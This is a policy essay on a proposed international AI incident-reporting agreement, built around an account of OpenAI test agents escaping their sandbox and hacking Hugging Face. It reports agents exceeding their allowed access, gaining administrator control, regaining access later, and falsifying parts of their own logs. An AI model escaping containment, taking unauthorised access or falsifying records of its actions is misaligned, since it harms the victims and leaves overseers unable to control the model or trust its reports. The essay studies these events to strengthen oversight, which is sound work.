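The international report would have been useless as a warning about the attack itself, because it would have reached other governments up to two days after they could read about the attack in the news. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

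Notices about the earlier signs could have been more useful. A notice in late May would have arrived six weeks before the attack. The notice due on 6 July would have reached the national authority the day before the tests resumed. An official could then have asked whether the new precautions were good enough and ordered a delay. Only the national law would have provided that chance, because foreign governments would not have heard until 8 July, when the agents were already getting out again.

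The authority might well have missed the chance. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test in June, and an official with less information could easily have agreed. OpenAI also says that in early July the importance of the message board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting incidents. This is why the sample's reporting deadline runs from when *anyone* working for the developer learns of an event. If it ran from when senior managers understood what had happened, the first report would still not have been due until late July.

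OpenAI and Hugging Face realized they were investigating the same event when they compared the stolen login details each had found. This suggests improving the sample agreement by letting organizations that an unknown AI system has attacked report to their national authority too. The international body could then match their notices with those from developers, which would make it harder for developers to keep quiet about an attack on someone else.

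### No red line crossed

On the public evidence, the agents did not replicate. They ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and took data from them, but OpenAI's account describes scripts that followed the agents' commands, not working copies of a model. One agent handed its work to another, which METR calls its successor, but OpenAI had launched both. OpenAI was also responsible for the large number of agents.

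The attack did not involve weapons of mass destruction either. The Beijing scientists' rule against autonomous cyberattacks, one of the stricter texts, might apply if Hugging Face's losses were serious enough. A ban on systems *capable* of replication might also have covered OpenAI's internal model, since it could take control of other people's servers, but nobody has shown publicly that it could have moved itself to them.

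The United States would have been responsible for reporting, because both companies are American. In its 2026 annual report, it could truthfully have stated that no AI system crossed either red line in the Hugging Face case. A reader who saw only that statement would have missed one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. The sample agreement avoids this by counting escapes as incidents even when they cross neither red line.

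### What the report would have added

OpenAI published more than the sample agreement would have required. Its own report had 37 pages and the one by METR and Redwood had 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But it published them by choice, and only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A legal duty would matter most for incidents that the victim does not notice or the company prefers not to discuss.

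In November, California's attorney general alleged in a complaint that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the complaint. If the figures are right, OpenAI had told the public about at most about a third of the incidents. Having to report an annual total to the authority would have forced the company to either reveal the gap or give a false number.

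The sample agreement would also have helped other countries. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company had not disclosed it. The agreement would have entitled Germany to a notice within three days after anyone at OpenAI found out. Australia would also have been entitled to a notice after an OpenAI model entered its health statistics service in June.

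Officials could miss important notices if they received too many. If one company had 80 incidents, all frontier developers together might have several hundred a year, and the May notice could have been one of dozens in an official's inbox. The international body would need staff to sort the notices, at least by noting which ones involved the same weakness or the same victim.

The logs behind the reports may not be reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified part of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. All the cases it saw were small, and most were easy-to-spot tests. A developer that relied on such logs could still send the authority an incorrect account in good faith, so national law should require companies to keep a second set of logs that the AI system cannot access.

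### Lawsuits and inquiries

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. An official at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Prosecutors therefore turned to older laws. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a group of 15 states demanded more information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson 2026,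 *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones the state considers unlawful. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. A thousand violations would cost them $5 million in total, so the court-ordered changes and the lost profits could matter much more than the penalties. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

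The European Commission has a newer law but may be unable to use it. In October its AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. The office had found both companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the answers, and it might not open formal investigations until January.

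The EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such research. The sample agreement removes the doubt by covering tests explicitly.

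These cases show that national and regional authorities can investigate a company without an international inspector. But they acted months after a public scandal, and the sample agreement would have given them a reason to start earlier.

### When a breach pays

Enforcement deters a company or government if the expected punishment is larger than the benefit of breaking the rule. Let G be the gain from a breach, p the chance of exposure and L the loss if others find out. A breach pays if

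G > p × L

Suppose that skipping a safeguard gains a developer 10, in any unit of money, and that exposure would cost it 40.

| Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss | Does a breach with a gain of 10 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | Yes |
| 25% | 40 | 10 | No, the two are equal |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | No, the two are equal |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | No |

Exposure must therefore be at least 25 percent likely to deter the developer. If it is only 10 percent likely, the loss has to reach 100. The numbers are illustrative and apply to a developer that weighs gains and losses calmly. A company that believes it is about to lose a race may value the gain much more highly.

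OpenAI did not decide to attack Hugging Face, so for accidents like this one, the relevant breach is poor containment. That breach is less likely to be exposed, because an accident has to happen first. If weak safeguards have a 20 percent chance of causing an escape, and outsiders discover half of all escapes, the chance of exposure is 10 percent.

Reporting can change p and L but hardly affects G, because a company saves the same amount on safeguards whether or not its government files a report. Exact figures raise p, and a separate penalty for false reports raises L. But a vague report that nobody reads does not raise the chance of exposure, and a powerful state may lose almost nothing even when others catch it.

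A similar calculation shows why the sample agreement punishes concealment so heavily. Suppose a company loses 5 from bad publicity if it honestly reports an incident. If it keeps quiet, it faces a 10 percent chance of losing 40, an average loss of 4, so it does better by staying silent. An extra penalty of 20 for concealment raises the possible loss to 60 and the average loss to 6, so the company does better by reporting.

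Researchers have paid more attention to p than to L. *How to Catch a GPU* ends its analysis at detection and leaves open what response would deter violations. The sample agreement has the same weakness at the international level, because it imposes no penalty on a state that breaks it. Any punishment would have to come from national courts or from other governments acting on their own.

### Checks without inspectors

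Outsiders can check parts of a report without site visits. They can read the law it describes and test whether public models make it easier to build weapons. Large computing sites are visible from outside, and *How to Catch a GPU* cites evidence that states could detect a site containing the equivalent of about 10,000 advanced AI chips. That figure comes from a single analysis, and according to the survey, researchers have hardly studied attempts to hide such sites.

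A copy of a model on a rented server is much harder to find than a data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions that frontier models can take up terabytes, which may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect. But the company that runs the network would be the one to notice, not a foreign government.

Compliance is easier to check for nuclear weapons than for AI. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only one of them, and experts could tell them apart by physical measurements. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens that all experts would accept.

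Chinese and Western researchers looked for ways to narrow this gap in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings that produced the Beijing statement. They first turned general goals into specific claims that others can check. They then discussed oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary but not equally mature. The examples in the table illustrate how each could apply to the sample agreement.

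| Approach | Possible use | Does it go beyond the minimal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Regulators, auditors or whistleblowers check a developer's claims | Only if foreign or international auditors take part |
| Proof-based | A report includes mathematical evidence that a certain test ran on a certain model | Slightly: others can verify the claim, but nobody enters the site |
| Infrastructure-based | Chips or attached devices record how a data centre uses its computers | Yes, if other states monitor the records or help to control the devices |

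National oversight is already part of the minimal model, because the state's own authority carries it out. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a verification mechanism, alongside audit trails that are hard to falsify. It also warns that developers' self-reports cannot replace outside checks.

Proof-based methods may be the best next step for states that refuse inspectors. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* points out that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing the model or its data. A company might prove that it tested the model it released rather than a safer one, but it could not prove this way that no copy exists anywhere, because a proof covers only the systems connected to it.

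Infrastructure-based methods could reveal more but would require states to trust the equipment. If American engineers designed a monitoring device, China would worry about spying, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese device. The Safe AI Forum paper therefore considers how both countries could develop verification tools that each would trust. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, although some would need major investments first.

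### Objections and replies

The sample agreement would not stop a secret state weapons programme. A government that breaks the rule can still report that it complied, so its report proves very little, and proof-based methods would not help if the government never connected the secret system to them. The minimal model has no good answer to this objection. Supporters can only say that the agreement is for companies and accidents, and governments should not present it as anything more.

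Critics can also point to models that companies keep for internal use. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and only a small number of its staff used it. Foreign governments could not have tested it, and many people outside the company did not know it existed. California's duty to report on internal use is less strict than it looks, because a company may propose its own "reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

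The sample agreement covers internal models from the start, so hiding one from the national authority would be illegal. This improves on laws that apply only once a product goes on sale. But the authority would still hear about most internal models only from their developers, so finding hidden ones would depend largely on protected whistleblowers.

Speed is a strong objection to relying on reports. The agents went from one process to administrator-level access in less time than the sample agreement gives a developer to send its first notice. No reporting system could have interrupted the attack. Reports can only help prevent the next one, so automatic monitoring inside the company has to stop an attack in progress.

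Still, dangerous incidents sometimes come with warning. The early signs at OpenAI went back to May. There was also further trouble after the attack. On 19 July, agents in a separate test regained administrator access inside OpenAI by using material that earlier agents had left behind. A prompt report can therefore be useful even when it comes too late for the first victim.

### False reassurance and starting small

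A weak agreement can make people feel safer than they are. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, writing that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which then failed to cover an attack by one of the largest developers. If the risk of false reassurance was a good reason to reject SB 1047, it is at least as serious a concern with SB 53.

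The international body could reduce this danger by stating on every report that nobody had verified it, and by listing what the agreement doesn't cover. Politicians would probably drop the warning when quoting the results, but it would still help journalists and other governments, who are more likely to look for it.

California's experience is also the best available evidence on whether a weak deal replaces a stronger one. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

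But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, so the weaker law did not displace it, and the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The state already had an office, a reporting procedure and a law it could amend. This supports starting small, although the pressure to strengthen the law came only after a serious attack on another company, and a first accident with a biological weapon could be far worse.

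Some advocates of very strong controls also accept smaller first steps. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), for example, describe stages leading up to their proposed agreement on superintelligence. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact that would not depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The sample agreement contains warning signs but leaves the brakes to each national authority.

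An eighth article could set a date for a vote on outside audits, such as two years after the agreement takes effect, to avoid delays like those over biological inspections and nuclear safety. A two-thirds majority would be enough to adopt the audits, but only for the states that voted in favour. The article could also require an emergency meeting whenever an AI system copied itself onto servers in another country, and a pause on similar tests until the developer explained the cause.

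If the United States and China refused to sign such a text, negotiators could drop the majority vote but keep the date. Governments that wanted to stop at reports would then at least have to defend that choice in public. The emergency pause is more important to keep, because it would apply when another two years of reports would be least useful.
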